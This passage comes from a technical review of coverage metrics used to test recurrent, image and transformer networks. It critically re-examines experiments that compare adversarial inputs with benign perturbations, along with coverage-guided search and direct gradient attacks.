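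They report detection accuracies of 97% for images and 89% for speech, but these figures are areas under the ROC curve (AUROC), which measure how often a detector ranks a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Random guessing would score 50%. On an LSTM that classifies digits, the best scores were 96.6% for a one-step gradient attack and 93.0% and 93.4% for two other attacks. The best score on DeepSpeech, an open-source speech recogniser, was 89.3%.

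Each of these is the best of 26 combinations of map and similarity measure. The lowest score on the digit LSTM was about 73%, but half of the 26 speech results were within one point of guessing. Most of the failures on speech came from fine maps, which have very small boxes. With these maps, even two ordinary recordings of the same words may have few states in common, so a low similarity is no longer suspicious. A tester would have to choose the map before knowing which works best, so they should expect a lower score than the best reported.

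The detection experiment compared adversarial inputs with unaltered ones. It did not include noisy images that the network still classified correctly, so the detector may have partly learned to recognise noise. Du and colleagues tested the method on one speech recogniser and two digit classifiers, not on text or video classifiers. Film reviews with the same label vary far more than images of the same digit, so the method might work less well on reviews.

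In a separate DeepStellar experiment, Du and colleagues measured how coverage changed when they added either 1,100 mildly altered recordings or 1,100 adversarial ones to 100 original recordings. On a coarse map, state coverage rose from 67.9% to 74.5% with the mildly altered recordings and to 74.1% with the adversarial ones. On a finer map, it rose from 13.7% to 26.0% and 35.4%, respectively. Mild changes alone therefore produced much of the increase, and the adversarial recordings covered more states than the mildly altered ones only on the finer map.

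The adversarial recordings' higher coverage has several possible causes. The mild changes included different speeds, volumes and background noise, while the attacks forced the network to transcribe one of 11 chosen commands. Du and colleagues suggest that the adversarial recordings covered more because their transcripts contained more errors on average. For the digit LSTM, adding 10,000 adversarial images to 100 originals raised state coverage from 54.6% to 81.8% on one map. Du and colleagues had also generated 10,000 altered images but left them out of this test because they were all benign, although benign images would have been a useful comparison for the adversarial ones.

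### The same design on language models

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) later applied the design to four language models in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*. They started with 1,500 ordinary queries and added 500 of another type. Paraphrases of ordinary queries raised neuron coverage in the attention layers by an average of 3.2%, while jailbreak queries, which are written to get past a model's safety training, raised it by 15.2%. Harmful requests without a jailbreak template raised it by about 6%, so subject matter probably accounts for some of the difference.

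Two of the four models had no safety training for a jailbreak to bypass, but the jailbreak queries still raised their coverage by 7.9% and 24.1%. These queries raised coverage in both models more than plain harmful requests did, which Zhou and colleagues suggest may be due to unusual templates and instructions or more varied outputs.

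## Experiments that separate errors from added noise

The testRNN coverage curves can't separate the effect of misclassification from the effect of changing the inputs. A matched control would separate them, using the same number of inputs, made from the same seeds with the same kinds of change, that the model still classifies correctly. If the control raises coverage as much as the adversarial inputs do, the new coverage comes from the changes, and misclassification contributes little.

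Some experiments on images control for part of this. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* keeps a suite of handwritten digits at 1,000 images and replaces a share of them, such as 1% or 10%, with adversarial ones. Because the suite stays the same size, any rise in coverage can't come from running more tests, but it can still come from the perturbation. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks* (2023) compares attacks with random noise on the image network VGG16. Both raised neuron coverage, the attacks only slightly faster. Stronger perturbations also raised it faster, so a good control has to match the strength of the perturbations as well as the number of inputs.

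### A matched control on transformers

Ren and colleagues ran such a control on six language models. BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa are encoder-only models, which relate each word to the words on both sides of it. GPT-2 and Llama-2 are decoder-only models, which relate each word only to earlier ones. T5 combines an encoder and a decoder. The models have between 12 million and 7 billion parameters, and the newest dates from 2023. Ren and colleagues trained them on four classification tasks: news topics, film-review sentiment, whether two questions are equivalent, and whether one sentence follows from another.

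For each model and task, they prepared three sets of texts:

- The originals were 5,000 test inputs that the model classified correctly, with equal numbers from each class.
- The noise set contained 5,000 altered versions of the originals, with changes to letters or words that left the model's label the same.
- The error set contained 5,000 versions that DeepWordBug, TextFooler or TextBugger had altered until the label changed.

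In one pair of questions about medicine, changing "How" to "Htow" left the label at "not equivalent", so the altered pair was noise. Changing "medicine" to "medicwne" switched the label to "equivalent", so that pair was an error.

Ren and colleagues measured the coverage of the originals, then measured it again after adding either the noise set or the error set. Each enlarged suite had 10,000 inputs. The originals already included texts from every class, so an adversarial text was unlikely to add much coverage merely by resembling ordinary texts of another class, as may have happened in the testRNN curves.

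The experiments used seven metrics: neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage, strong-activation coverage, the two versions of NLC, and causality-aware coverage. Causality-aware coverage treats each connection between neurons in neighbouring layers as a possible causal link. It applies a statistical independence test to the neurons' outputs and measures the share of links that the test suite reveals.

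There were 11 configurations, counting three settings each for neuron coverage and multisection coverage. Across three types of model, this gave 33 comparisons between noise and errors. Ren and colleagues repeated each comparison on five subsamples and applied a paired t-test, which checks whether the difference is consistent across subsamples.

### How much the errors added

On Llama-2, the original texts had a boundary coverage of 0.450. Adding the TextFooler texts raised it to 0.616, the TextBugger texts to 0.655 and the DeepWordBug texts to 0.675. Without a control, these increases don't show that errors trigger untested behaviour, because noise also raises coverage. Averaged over the decoder-only models, the noise set, whose texts the models still classified correctly, added 0.216, about 98% of the 0.221 added by the adversarial texts in the error set.

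The table gives the change in score for six configurations. In each cell, the first number is for noise and the second is for errors. An asterisk marks results where errors added significantly more than noise (t-test, p < 0.05).

| Metric | Decoder-only | Encoder-only | Encoder-decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 0.019 / 0.041* | 0.024 / 0.026* | 0.028 / 0.030* |
| Multisection, 100 sections | 0.038 / 0.042* | 0.028 / 0.029* | 0.042 / 0.044* |
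| Boundary | 0.216 / 0.221* | 0.193 / 0.198* | 0.208 / 0.199 |
| Strong activation | 0.218 / 0.226* | 0.194 / 0.201* | 0.206 / 0.209* |
| Causality-aware | 0.001 / 0.006* | 0.007 / 0.010* | 0.005 / 0.006* |
| NLC | −0.019 / −0.013 | −0.007 / −0.013 | −0.033 / −0.028 |

Four configurations showed a significant difference on all three model types: neuron coverage with the highest threshold, multisection coverage with the most sections, strong-activation coverage and causality-aware coverage. Boundary coverage showed a significant difference on two types, and neither version of NLC showed one on any. Some coarser settings left little room for a difference. With a threshold of 0.25, for example, the original inputs alone gave BERT 100% neuron coverage.

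Ren and colleagues report p-values for 26 comparisons, of which 16 were significant. Chance alone would produce about one, so the errors probably have some effect of their own. The effect is small, though, with significant differences ranging from 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points and all but one below one point. The exception was neuron coverage on decoder-only models, where errors added more than twice as much coverage as noise did. Causality-aware coverage also showed a large relative difference on those models, but its scores were very low to begin with (0.017 for the originals on Llama-2).

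The p-value for the encoder-decoder model is hard to reconcile with its scores. Noise raised boundary coverage more than errors did, yet the one-sided test of whether errors raised it more gave a p-value of 0.064. Such a test can't give a p-value below 0.5 when the average difference is in the opposite direction. Ren and colleagues describe the result as only just missing significance, but the printed scores don't support an effect of errors on this model.

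Ren and colleagues also give inconsistent figures for the average extra gain. The abstract and the summary of the results section give 0.32%, but the results section also gives 0.28%, based on total gains of 2.849 for errors and 2.757 for noise over the 33 comparisons. The gains in the printed table add up to only 1.596 and 1.520, an average difference of 0.23 percentage points. The 0.32% may be a relative increase, since they say they calculated the percentage by which one score exceeded the other, but they don't show the calculation. Errors gave a slightly larger average gain than noise by all three figures.

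The metrics did respond to some changes. In another experiment on Llama-2, boundary coverage was 0.327 for 5,000 texts from one class and 0.450 for 5,000 texts split between two classes. Including a second class made a difference of about 12 percentage points, compared with half a point for replacing noise with errors.

### How well the noise matched the attacks

Ren and colleagues say the noise and error sets differ only in whether the model classifies the texts correctly, which is too strong. An attack picks the words that most affect the model's prediction and keeps editing until the label changes, while random noise does neither. Ren and colleagues also don't report how many letters or words changed in each set. Even the small extra gain might come from heavier editing if the attacked texts had more edits, but if the noisy texts had more, the comparison would understate the effect of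 errors.

The attacks could supply a closer match. When TextFooler makes more than one replacement, the version just before the last replacement is a benign perturbed input with the same seed and all but one of the same edits. Comparing its coverage with that of the final adversarial input would come much closer to isolating the change of label.

The t-tests also have a narrow scope. Consistent results over five subsamples suggest that attacking other texts from the same datasets in the same way would produce a similar difference, but they are much weaker evidence about other attacks or newer models.

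### What averaging over tokens can hide

The results also depend on what counts as a neuron. A transformer is made of repeated blocks, each with an attention module and a feed-forward module. Ren and colleagues counted as a neuron every entry of four vectors in each block: the joined outputs of the attention heads, that vector after a further matrix multiplication, the middle layer of the feed-forward module, and that module's final output.

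Each of these neurons has a separate output for every token (a word or part of a word). Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's outputs over all the tokens in a text, which gave one number per neuron regardless of the text's length. They compared this with image networks, where the same filter slides over the whole picture and testers often average its outputs.

Averaging can hide a strong response to one word. If a neuron outputs 3.0 at one token in a 20-token text and 0.1 at the other 19, its average is 0.245, so it counts as inactive with a threshold of 0.25. In a ten-token text, the same response would give an average of 0.39, and the neuron would count as active. In a text of 256 tokens, the longest that Ren and colleagues allowed, raising one token's output by 10 would move the average by only 0.04.

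A changed word also affects the outputs at other tokens, because attention combines information across the text. This makes the average more sensitive than the example suggests. However, a classifier such as BERT usually computes its label from the vector at a single special token, and the average gives that token no more weight than any other. An error could therefore show clearly in that token's vector but barely affect the coverage score.

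*DeepTest* (2017), a method for testing networks that drive cars, averages the outputs of an image filter but unrolls recurrent layers, which preserves timing that averaging would discard. Treating every token of a transformer separately in this way would greatly increase the number of conditions.

The difference between noise and errors is therefore known to be small only for averaged outputs. A metric that kept each neuron's highest output, or used only the token that determines the label, might separate the two sets better. It might also react more strongly to every misspelling, including harmless ones. Ren and colleagues suggest that future work try selected tokens and layers, and include the query, key and value vectors they left out.

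### The evaluation of NLC

Yuan and colleagues had already asked whether coverage metrics respond to errors or merely to perturbation. Their evaluation of NLC includes an LSTM trained on film reviews, but that part tested input variety and involved no attacks. They shuffled the words of 100 reviews to make one set as large as the 17,500 test reviews and another ten times as large. They expected the real test reviews to score highest, followed by the larger shuffled set and then the smaller one. The table shows how much each set added to the coverage of the training data.

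| Metric | Real test reviews | Larger shuffled set | Smaller shuffled set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 2.19% | 2.55% | 1.00% |
| Multisection, 100 sections | 1.92% | 5.31% | 2.99% |
| Boundary | 0.12% | 0.13% | 0.04% |
| NLC | 1,279.81 | 132.99 | 11.01 |

NLC gave the expected order. Only one of the 26 configurations of older metrics, a version of surprise coverage, did the same. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the older metrics depend more on the number of inputs than on their variety.

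That is a reasonable reading of the results, but shuffled reviews are a questionable example of low variety for a recurrent network. Each new word order produces a different sequence of hidden states, and a tester interested in timing might want a metric that reflects this. The experiment also provides no evidence about errors, because it did not compare reviews the LSTM classified correctly with those it misclassified.

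For errors, Yuan and colleagues used three image networks trained on CIFAR-10 and two gradient attacks, PGD and CW (Carlini–Wagner). They attacked the training images, so that the adversarial images would contain no new subject matter, and also ran PGD on the test images. Because boundary coverage rose under attack, they suspected that it was reacting to the perturbation. To check, they perturbed 1,000 test images with each method without changing the network's predictions. These are the results for one network, ResNet50:

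| Images added to the training data | Approximate number | Boundary coverage added | NLC added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered test images | 10,000 | 0% | 1.0 |
| CW attacks on training images | 50,000 | 3.94% | 2.4 |
| PGD attacks on training images | 50,000 | 13.83% | 22.9 |
| PGD attacks on test images | 10,000 | 9.17% | 8.6 |
| CW perturbation, same prediction | 1,000 | 3.33% | 0.13 |
| PGD perturbation, same prediction | 1,000 | 0% | 0.20 |

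The CW results support their suspicion. A thousand images whose predictions had not changed added most of the boundary coverage that about 50,000 attacked images did. With PGD, the images with unchanged predictions added no boundary coverage. But PGD at full strength changed the prediction for over 98% of training images, so the perturbations that left predictions unchanged were probably weaker. The sets also differ in size and, in most of these comparisons, in their seeds, so the experiment is a useful check on boundary coverage but not a matched control.

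Yuan and colleagues argue that a good metric should score the perturbed images with unchanged predictions above zero but below the ordinary test set. These images have varied content, so they should produce some coverage, but there are only a tenth as many of them as in the test set and they cause no new errors. NLC met this condition for all three networks and both attacks, while boundary and strong-activation coverage never met it.

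NLC's response to errors did not carry over to text. When Ren and colleagues added adversarial texts to the originals on Llama-2, the ordinary version of NLC fell from 0.180 to between 0.162 and 0.177. It can fall this way when new inputs stay close to existing ones. The version that can only increase did rise in some cases, but its value depends on the order in which the tests are run.

### What 44 against 46 can support

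Kim and colleagues reject the assumption that perturbed inputs with unchanged predictions should score low. They argue that coverage is different from the ability to reveal faults. A suite made up entirely of unusual cases may find many faults while leaving ordinary behaviour untested, just as a single failing test of a conventional program usually runs little of its code. They also think perturbed inputs are useful tests even when the predictions don't change. An attack pushes an image towards the boundary between two labels without necessarily crossing it, and images near the boundary are the most likely to change label when developers retrain the model.

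To test this, Kim and colleagues used DeepCrime, a tool that plants faults resembling developers' mistakes, to produce 101 faulty CIFAR-10 models, known as mutants. They compared the original test set with a version whose adversarial perturbations left the original predictions unchanged. The original images exposed 44 mutants and the perturbed images exposed 46. Kim and colleagues say this directly contradicts the ordering that Yuan and colleagues assumed.

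A difference of two mutants can't show that the perturbed set is better. Both sets ran on the same mutants, so only those that one set exposed and the other missed can distinguish them. In the case most favourable to the perturbed set, it exposed all 44 that the original set did, plus two more. If each set were equally likely to expose a mutant that the other missed, the same set would expose both extra mutants half the time, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.5. The evidence is weaker if the perturbed set missed any of those 44.

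The result is more useful as evidence that the perturbed images are not much worse than the original tests. Even that conclusion depends on how many mutants both sets exposed, which Kim and colleagues don't report. Together, the two sets exposed between 46 and 90 mutants. If the total was near 46, the perturbed images added almost nothing to the original tests. If it was near 90, the two sets found mostly different faults, and a tester would have good reason to run both.

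Yuan and colleagues expected a low score partly because their perturbed set was a tenth the size of the test set, whereas Kim and colleagues appear to have perturbed the whole test set. Kim and colleagues' result therefore does not show how 1,000 perturbed images would compare with 10,000 ordinary ones, and it does not measure coverage. But it weakens the claim that inputs with unchanged predictions have little value as tests, and so weakens the case for marking a metric down when it gives those inputs a high score.

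Kim and colleagues also questioned the assumption about variety, though they call these experiments preliminary. They took 100 random CIFAR-10 images, made noisy copies until the set was as large as the test set, and compared histograms of the neurons' outputs with those from the full test set. The difference was nearly 200 times smaller than when all 100 images came from a single cluster of similar images. A small random sample can therefore preserve much of the range of a network's responses, at least by this measure. However, histograms of individual outputs don't show which outputs occur together, which is a large part of what NLC measures.

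### Recurrent and video classifiers

No one appears to have published a matched control for recurrent text classifiers or for video classifiers. The closest experiment on recurrent networks is in Guo and colleagues' RNN-Test study, which compared attacks to random changes on a language model, a spelling corrector and a speech recogniser. The random changes replaced a word or letter in the text, or added noise to the recording. With equal numbers of inputs, the methods' coverage scores differed by at most about 5%, and neuron coverage was almost the same for all.

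This agrees with the findings on transformers, but the random inputs made the output worse in about 65% of cases for the spelling corrector and 41% for the speech recogniser, so both sides of the comparison mix errors with noise. The experiment was small, with 25 sentences for the language model, 160 for the spelling corrector and 20 recordings for the speech recogniser. The DeepStellar comparison of mildly altered and adversarial recordings used equal numbers of each but did not match the kinds of change.

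It is therefore unknown how much of the rise in temporal coverage on the film-review LSTM came from errors. The results on transformers give reason to expect that much of it came from the edits, but they aren't conclusive, because temporal coverage tracks the hidden state over time, while Ren and colleagues averaged over time.

For video, a close match should be easy to produce. A tester can compute an attack on a clip and then scale the noise down until the correct label returns. Versions just above and just below that point would have the same seed, the same noise pattern and almost the same strength, but different labels. If the adversarial versions covered clearly more of the LSTM's conditions than the benign ones, that would be much better evidence that the metric responds to errors than the existing curves are.

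## Coverage-guided search compared with direct attack

A coverage metric that barely distinguishes errors from noise could still help a tester find failures. Coverage-guided search uses the metric to decide which changed inputs to keep and change again. A direct attack ignores coverage and changes the input to make the classifier give a wrong answer. Random mutation changes inputs without guidance, so the number of failures it finds is a baseline for the other two methods.

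### How testRNN searches

The tool by Huang and colleagues, testRNN, starts with a collection of seeds and repeats four steps until coverage reaches a target:

1. It picks an input from the collection, preferring those that nearly meet an unmet coverage condition or have caused errors.
2. It changes the input.
3. It adds the result to the collection and records which seed it came from.
4. It applies the distance oracle and saves the new input if it counts as a failure.

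In the printed algorithm, step 4 compares the new label with the label of the input picked in step 1, which may already have been changed. If that input was already misclassified, a change that restored the correct label would count as a failure. The definition in the text compares against the labelled original instead, so this may be a slip in the pseudocode.

testRNN first changes inputs at random. It adds Gaussian noise to digit images and video frames, and it edits the words in reviews in four ways (synonym, insertion, swap and deletion). When random changes stop raising coverage, it switches to a genetic search for an input that meets a particular condition. The search starts with the test closest to meeting that condition and makes several randomly changed copies. It keeps the best of the copies and their parent, changes those again, and continues until an input meets the condition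 or the rounds run out. Genetic algorithms usually also combine pairs of parents, but joining parts of two reviews could produce nonsense, so Huang and colleagues left that step out.

"Best" means closest to the condition. For boundary and step-wise coverage, the distance is the threshold minus the current value. For temporal coverage, the search has a target string of symbols. If $z_j$ is the standardised average of segment $j$ and $u_j$ is the range of values for the symbol wanted there, the distance is

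$$
J(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{w} \mathrm{dist}(z_j, u_j)
$$

where dist is zero if $z_j$ is inside the range and otherwise the gap to its nearest edge. The example text in the section on recurrent metrics had segment values of −0.8, 1.1, 0.0, −0.7 and 0.1, which gave the string acbab. If the target is bbcca, the gaps are 0.37, 0.67, 0.43, 1.13 and 0.53, for a total of 3.13. An edit that lowers the total can survive even if it doesn't yet change any symbol.

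The distance does not depend on the label, so the genetic search can meet its target without finding a failure, and any failures it finds are by-products.

### Random and targeted search at 10,000 tests

Huang and colleagues ran random and targeted search from 200 seeds and averaged the results over five runs. They generated 2,000 tests for the molecule model and 10,000 for each of the others. Each cell gives the number for random search first, then the number for targeted search.

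| Model | Temporal coverage | Failures | Seeds with a failure | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 66% → 79% | 226 → 244 | 18 → 32 | 1.18 → 1.50 |
| Film reviews | 77% → 82% | 308 → 367 | 88 → 97 | 0.136 → 0.103 |
| Molecules | 91% → 95% | 812 → 834 | 190 → 194 | not reported |
| Video (UCF101) | 31% → 66% | 3,613 → 4,201 | 112 → 156 | 1.03 → 1.25 |

On some models, failures rose much less than coverage. On video, temporal coverage more than doubled but failures rose by only 16%. On digits, targeted search raised boundary coverage from 57% to 100% and step-wise coverage from 52% to 100%, but found only 8% more failures. On film reviews, failures rose by 19% although temporal coverage rose by only five percentage points. The size of a coverage gain was therefore a poor guide to the rise in failures. Huang and colleagues don't report how much the five runs varied, so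 the 18 extra failures on digits could be due to chance.

The number of seeds with a failure is more informative than the total number of failures. Random search on video found about 32 failures for each clip that had any. Many of these were probably the same clip with slightly different noise, so fixing one might fix most of them. Targeted search made 156 of the 200 clips fail at least once, 39% more clips than random search. This is the best evidence in the testRNN experiments that guidance helps, although clips can share a cause of failure or have more than one.

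Some of the improvement may come from stronger noise, which is more likely to change a label, rather than from coverage. The average change was 21% larger on video and 27% larger on digits. Film reviews are a better test because targeted search made smaller changes there and still caused more failures, although only nine more reviews failed.

The searches may also have used very different amounts of computation. As the algorithm is written, each genetic search adds only its best input to the test suite. A search that keeps five parents, makes ten copies of each and runs for 20 rounds would try nearly 1,000 inputs to add one test. Huang and colleagues don't say how many inputs the model processed in total. Random search might have found as many failures with the same number of model runs.

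Counts of failing seeds are also hard to compare when the number of tests differs. Huang and colleagues propose judging two models by the failures found when each reaches the same coverage target. For one film-review model, reaching the target took 5,841 tests, of which 3.9% failed, and the failures came from 138 seeds. For another, it took 1,575 tests, of which 4.7% failed, and the failures came from 68 seeds. The first model looks more robust by failure rate and the second by number of failing seeds, but the second was also given far fewer tests.

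### RNN-Test's gradient search

The RNN-Test method by Guo and colleagues uses gradients, as an attack does, but its objective contains no correct answer. It chooses a step $t$ at random and changes the input to increase

$$
\sum_{l} \bigl(h_{t-1}^{l} + c_t^{l} - h_t^{l}\bigr) \; + \; \sum_{k} e_k
$$

The first sum covers the network's layers $l$. The hidden state $h_t$ tends to rise with the previous hidden state and the current cell state, so pushing those two up and $h_t$ down makes the states inconsistent. The second sum raises coverage by increasing selected values $e_k$ that are close to meeting an unmet condition.

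In an LSTM, the hidden state is the output gate multiplied by tanh of the cell state. If a positive entry of the cell state rises while the matching entry of the hidden state falls, the output gate's value must have fallen. For example, if the cell entry rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the gate falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the hidden entry drops from 0.37 to 0.21. Guo and colleagues expect unusual combinations like this to spread through later steps and cause errors.

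For speech, RNN-Test adds the resulting perturbation to the recording. For text, it moves the vector of one word or letter along the gradient in growing steps until the nearest vector belongs to a different word or letter, then substitutes that one. The substitute is always a real word or letter, but it may change the meaning. In one example, RNN-Test changed "Monday" to "$" at the end of "no it was n't black Monday". The language model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 260 to 514, but a person would also find the new text hard to continue.

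Guo and colleagues compared their search with random changes and with a one-step gradient attack. They also ran coverage guidance without the inconsistency term. The table shows how often the changed inputs made the output worse.

| Search | Spell checker | Speech recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 64.6% | 40.7% |
| One-step gradient attack | 73.6% | 90.0% |
| Neuron coverage alone | 73.6% | 10.0% |
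| Hidden state coverage alone | 75.0% | 40.0% |
| Cell state coverage alone | 77.8% | 55.0% |
| Inconsistency and hidden state coverage | 73.6% | 100% |
| Inconsistency and cell state coverage | 76.4% | 100% |

Cell state coverage alone did best on the spell checker, but it beat the full method by only about two sentences out of 160. On speech, coverage alone did little better than random noise at best, so most of the full method's success probably came from the inconsistency term. Adding either form of state coverage to the gradient attack left its success rate on speech at 90%. Guo and colleagues don't report a success rate for the inconsistency term alone, so it is unknown how much coverage contributed to the 100%.

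### Each tool on its own terms

RNN-Test appears to beat testRNN easily on handwritten digits. Starting from 500 images, it produced failures for 348 (69.6%) with hidden state coverage and 279 (55.8%) with cell state coverage. The targeted search in testRNN produced 63 failures in 2,000 tests (3.15%). Guo and colleagues copied this last figure from an earlier version of the testRNN paper, and the two teams used different digit models.

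The percentages also measure different things. RNN-Test follows the gradient from a seed image until it finds a failure and then moves to the next seed, so 69.6% is the share of seeds that led to a failure. The testRNN figure is the share of all changed inputs that failed. In the later testRNN experiment, 32 of 200 digit seeds (16%) led to at least one failure. By that measure, RNN-Test's advantage is about four to one instead of 22 to one. This comparison is still rough, because the tools limited the size of the change differently.

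Huang and colleagues compared testRNN with DeepStellar by generating 100,000 tests from 100 digit images with each tool:

| Search | Failures |
|---|---|
| DeepStellar, guided by state coverage | 1,588 |
| DeepStellar, guided by transition coverage | 1,661 |
| testRNN, random | 1,778 |
| testRNN, targeted | 1,830 |

They conclude that testRNN is better at finding bugs. However, testRNN also beat both versions of DeepStellar when it searched randomly, without coverage guidance. The tools' results must therefore differ largely because of something else, such as how they alter the images. Targeted search found only 3% more failures than random search, although it raised testRNN's three coverage scores from 57%, 67% and 70% to 100%.

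Huang and colleagues also argue that testRNN's failures are more varied than those of a gradient attack. For a set of $n$ failing inputs $x_i$ made from one seed $x_0$, they measure variety as

$$
D = -\frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\langle x_i - x_0,\; x_j - x_0 \rangle}{\lVert x_i - x_0 \rVert \, \lVert x_j - x_0 \rVert}
$$

Each term is the cosine of the angle between two changes. If all the changes point the same way, the score is −1. If they point in many unrelated directions, it is close to 0. (Huang and colleagues give the range as −1 to 1, but the sum of the cosines can't be negative, so the score can't exceed 0.)

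| Search | Variety, seeds 1 and 2 | Average change, seeds 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| testRNN | −0.277, −0.289 | 0.006, 0.006 |
| DeepStellar | −0.468, −0.438 | 0.012, 0.010 |
| Gradient attack | −0.598, −0.556 | 0.014, 0.013 |

These results come from only two digit images. The measure also favours random noise, because two independent noise patterns over 784 pixels are almost at right angles, while repeated gradient attacks from the same image tend to move in similar directions. The scores therefore partly reflect how each method changes the image, and they don't show how many different faults it found.

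The size comparison has a similar problem. Huang and colleagues treat closeness to the seed as a sign that a failure could occur in practice. If the sizes are on the same scale as the digit oracle's radius of 0.01, the average input from the attack was too far from its seed to count as a failure. Pei and colleagues, by contrast, measured diversity by how far the generated inputs were from their seeds, so larger changes scored better.

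For text, Huang and colleagues print an altered film review from each method and say that testRNN's is much easier to understand. This is plausible, since RNN-Test picks words by gradient, but they report no reader ratings. Each team chose a measure that suits its goal. Success per seed favours RNN-Test, which reaches a failure quickly, while angular spread and small changes favour testRNN, which explores around the seed with noise.

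### Adding neuron coverage to an attack

A more controlled way to test guidance is to add coverage to an existing attack and vary its weight. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, did this with the PGD and CW attacks. They used eight image networks, of which four classified digits, two classified CIFAR-10 pictures and two predicted steering angles for a car. Their version of CW looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

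$$
\alpha L(x + \delta) + \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty + \lambda \sum_{l} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(o_l(x + \delta),\, U\bigr)
$$

The term $L$ falls as the network gets closer to a wrong answer, and the norm keeps the largest pixel change small. The last term measures how far each layer's outputs are from a uniform pattern $U$, in which every neuron is equally active. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to activating inactive neurons.

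The average success rate was 65% without the coverage term. It fell to 53% with $\lambda$ at 1 and to 35% with $\lambda$ at 100,000. Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images and calculated how neuron coverage correlated with three qualities:

- Coverage had a strong positive correlation with failures in only 2 of 64 results, and a negative one in 33.
- It had a strong positive correlation with naturalness in 1 of 64 results, and a negative one in 44. They measured naturalness with two automatic scores from research on image generation.
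- It had a strong positive correlation with an even spread of predicted classes in 3 of 64 results, and a negative one in 21.

They conclude that higher coverage leads to fewer failures, less natural images and more biased predictions. The evidence on naturalness is the most convincing. The average correlations between coverage and failures were mostly close to zero, which suggests no consistent relationship. The average correlation between coverage and the spread of classes was slightly positive for both attacks at every threshold, so the data don't show a general bias.

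They do demonstrate how a bias can arise. They took 30 images of each digit, all classified correctly, and altered them to raise neuron coverage by about 40%. The network then labelled 45% of the images as 8. In this dataset, images of an 8 tended to activate the most neurons to begin with, so moving other digits towards that class was an easy way to raise coverage. (They report an evenness score of 0.26 for these predictions, but by their formula it can't be below about 0.30 if one class has 45%.)

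The fall in attack success is weaker evidence against coverage than it looks. Adding any second goal leaves an attack less freedom to cause errors. The added term also pushes each image towards activating all the neurons at once, regardless of which ones earlier images have covered. A test suite can reach high coverage with images that each activate a few different neurons. The experiment is therefore evidence mainly against maximising activation in every input, and less against a search that keeps any input with a new effect.

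Harel-Canada and colleagues also examined tests made by DeepXplore and DeepTest, which do account for neurons not yet covered. Neither tool's results supported a strong link between coverage and failures. Many of the altered driving scenes were completely white but kept the original steering angle as the correct answer, so a wrong prediction on one of them reveals nothing about the network. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective of test generation, though they say they do not consider it useless.

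### Guidance on transformers

Ren and colleagues also tested coverage-guided search on transformer language models. They generated 10,000 altered texts from 1,000 originals by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. They avoided swapping the positions of words, as testRNN does, because this can change the meaning, as when "I saw a man with a telescope" becomes "I saw a telescope with a man".

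The guided search keeps a queue of texts, initially the 1,000 seeds. It takes a text from the queue, makes several altered versions and measures their coverage. Versions that the model misclassifies count as failures. If coverage has risen, the other versions join the queue.

| Guidance | Failures in 10,000 texts | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| None (random mutation) | 1,589 | not reported |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
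| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Strong-activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

Neuron coverage alone added only 15 failures, which could easily be chance. The three metrics together raised the failure rate from 15.89% to 20.45%, a difference of 4.56 percentage points, which matches the "4.56%" in the paper's abstract. The introduction gives 3.35%, which does not correspond to any difference in the table. The combined search found 29% more failures, though Ren and colleagues call the improvement slight. It also reduced output quality scores more on translation and summarisation, by 10.65% compared with 7.11% for random mutation.

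However, the gain may not come from coverage. Ren and colleagues describe the random baseline as mutating the initial texts, whereas the guided search also mutates texts it has already altered. Its later inputs can therefore contain several rounds of edits, which makes a changed label more likely whether or not the edits reached new internal behaviour. A rise in any one of the three metrics is enough to add an altered text to the queue, so using all three lets in more texts and may simply allow more edits to build up. A fairer baseline would return randomly chosen texts to the queue at the same rate. Ren and colleagues don't report how much the failing texts differed from their seeds or whether people would still give them the original labels.

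At random mutation's failure rate, a tester would need about 2,900 more texts to find another 456 failures. If processing those texts takes less time than measuring coverage, random mutation is the better choice. Ren and colleagues don't report the time for random mutation, so we can't tell from their table which method is better.

### Do the two methods find different failures?

The case for direct attacks is strongest when the goal is to find many failures with little effort. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared PGD, a direct attack, with DeepHunter, a coverage-guided tool that changes an image's brightness, contrast or blur, or rotates and shifts it. They generated 1,000 images with each method for each of eight image classifiers. Depending on the classifier, PGD caused errors on 88.7% to 100%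 of its images and DeepHunter on 61.7% to 94.4%. DeepHunter had the higher rate on only one classifier.

PGD's largest pixel changes were also about 3 to 100 times smaller. Huang and colleagues found the opposite, with the gradient attack making the larger changes. However, DeepHunter's rotations can change many pixels a lot without making the image look unnatural, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes pixel distance a less than ideal measure.

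They also modified the gradient attack to limit how much coverage changed, and it still succeeded almost every time. An attacker therefore doesn't need to reach new coverage conditions to find failures. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) reports that adversarial inputs occur throughout the space that coverage metrics divide up. It argues that earlier tools probably found failures by searching for wrong answers, and that high coverage contributed little. RNN-Test's speech results fit this explanation, since coverage alone did much worse than the full method.

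The strongest argument for guided search is that it finds failures that attacks miss. Yan and colleagues retrained three house-number classifiers on images from coverage-guided testing. The retrained networks correctly classified 78–84% of the images from DeepHunter, a coverage-guided tool, but at most 1.1% of those from PGD attacks. Training on PGD attacks instead raised accuracy under PGD from almost zero to 45–51%, but lowered accuracy on DeepHunter's images by about five percentage points. A developer who tested and retrained with PGD alone would have left most of the failures DeepHunter found unfixed.

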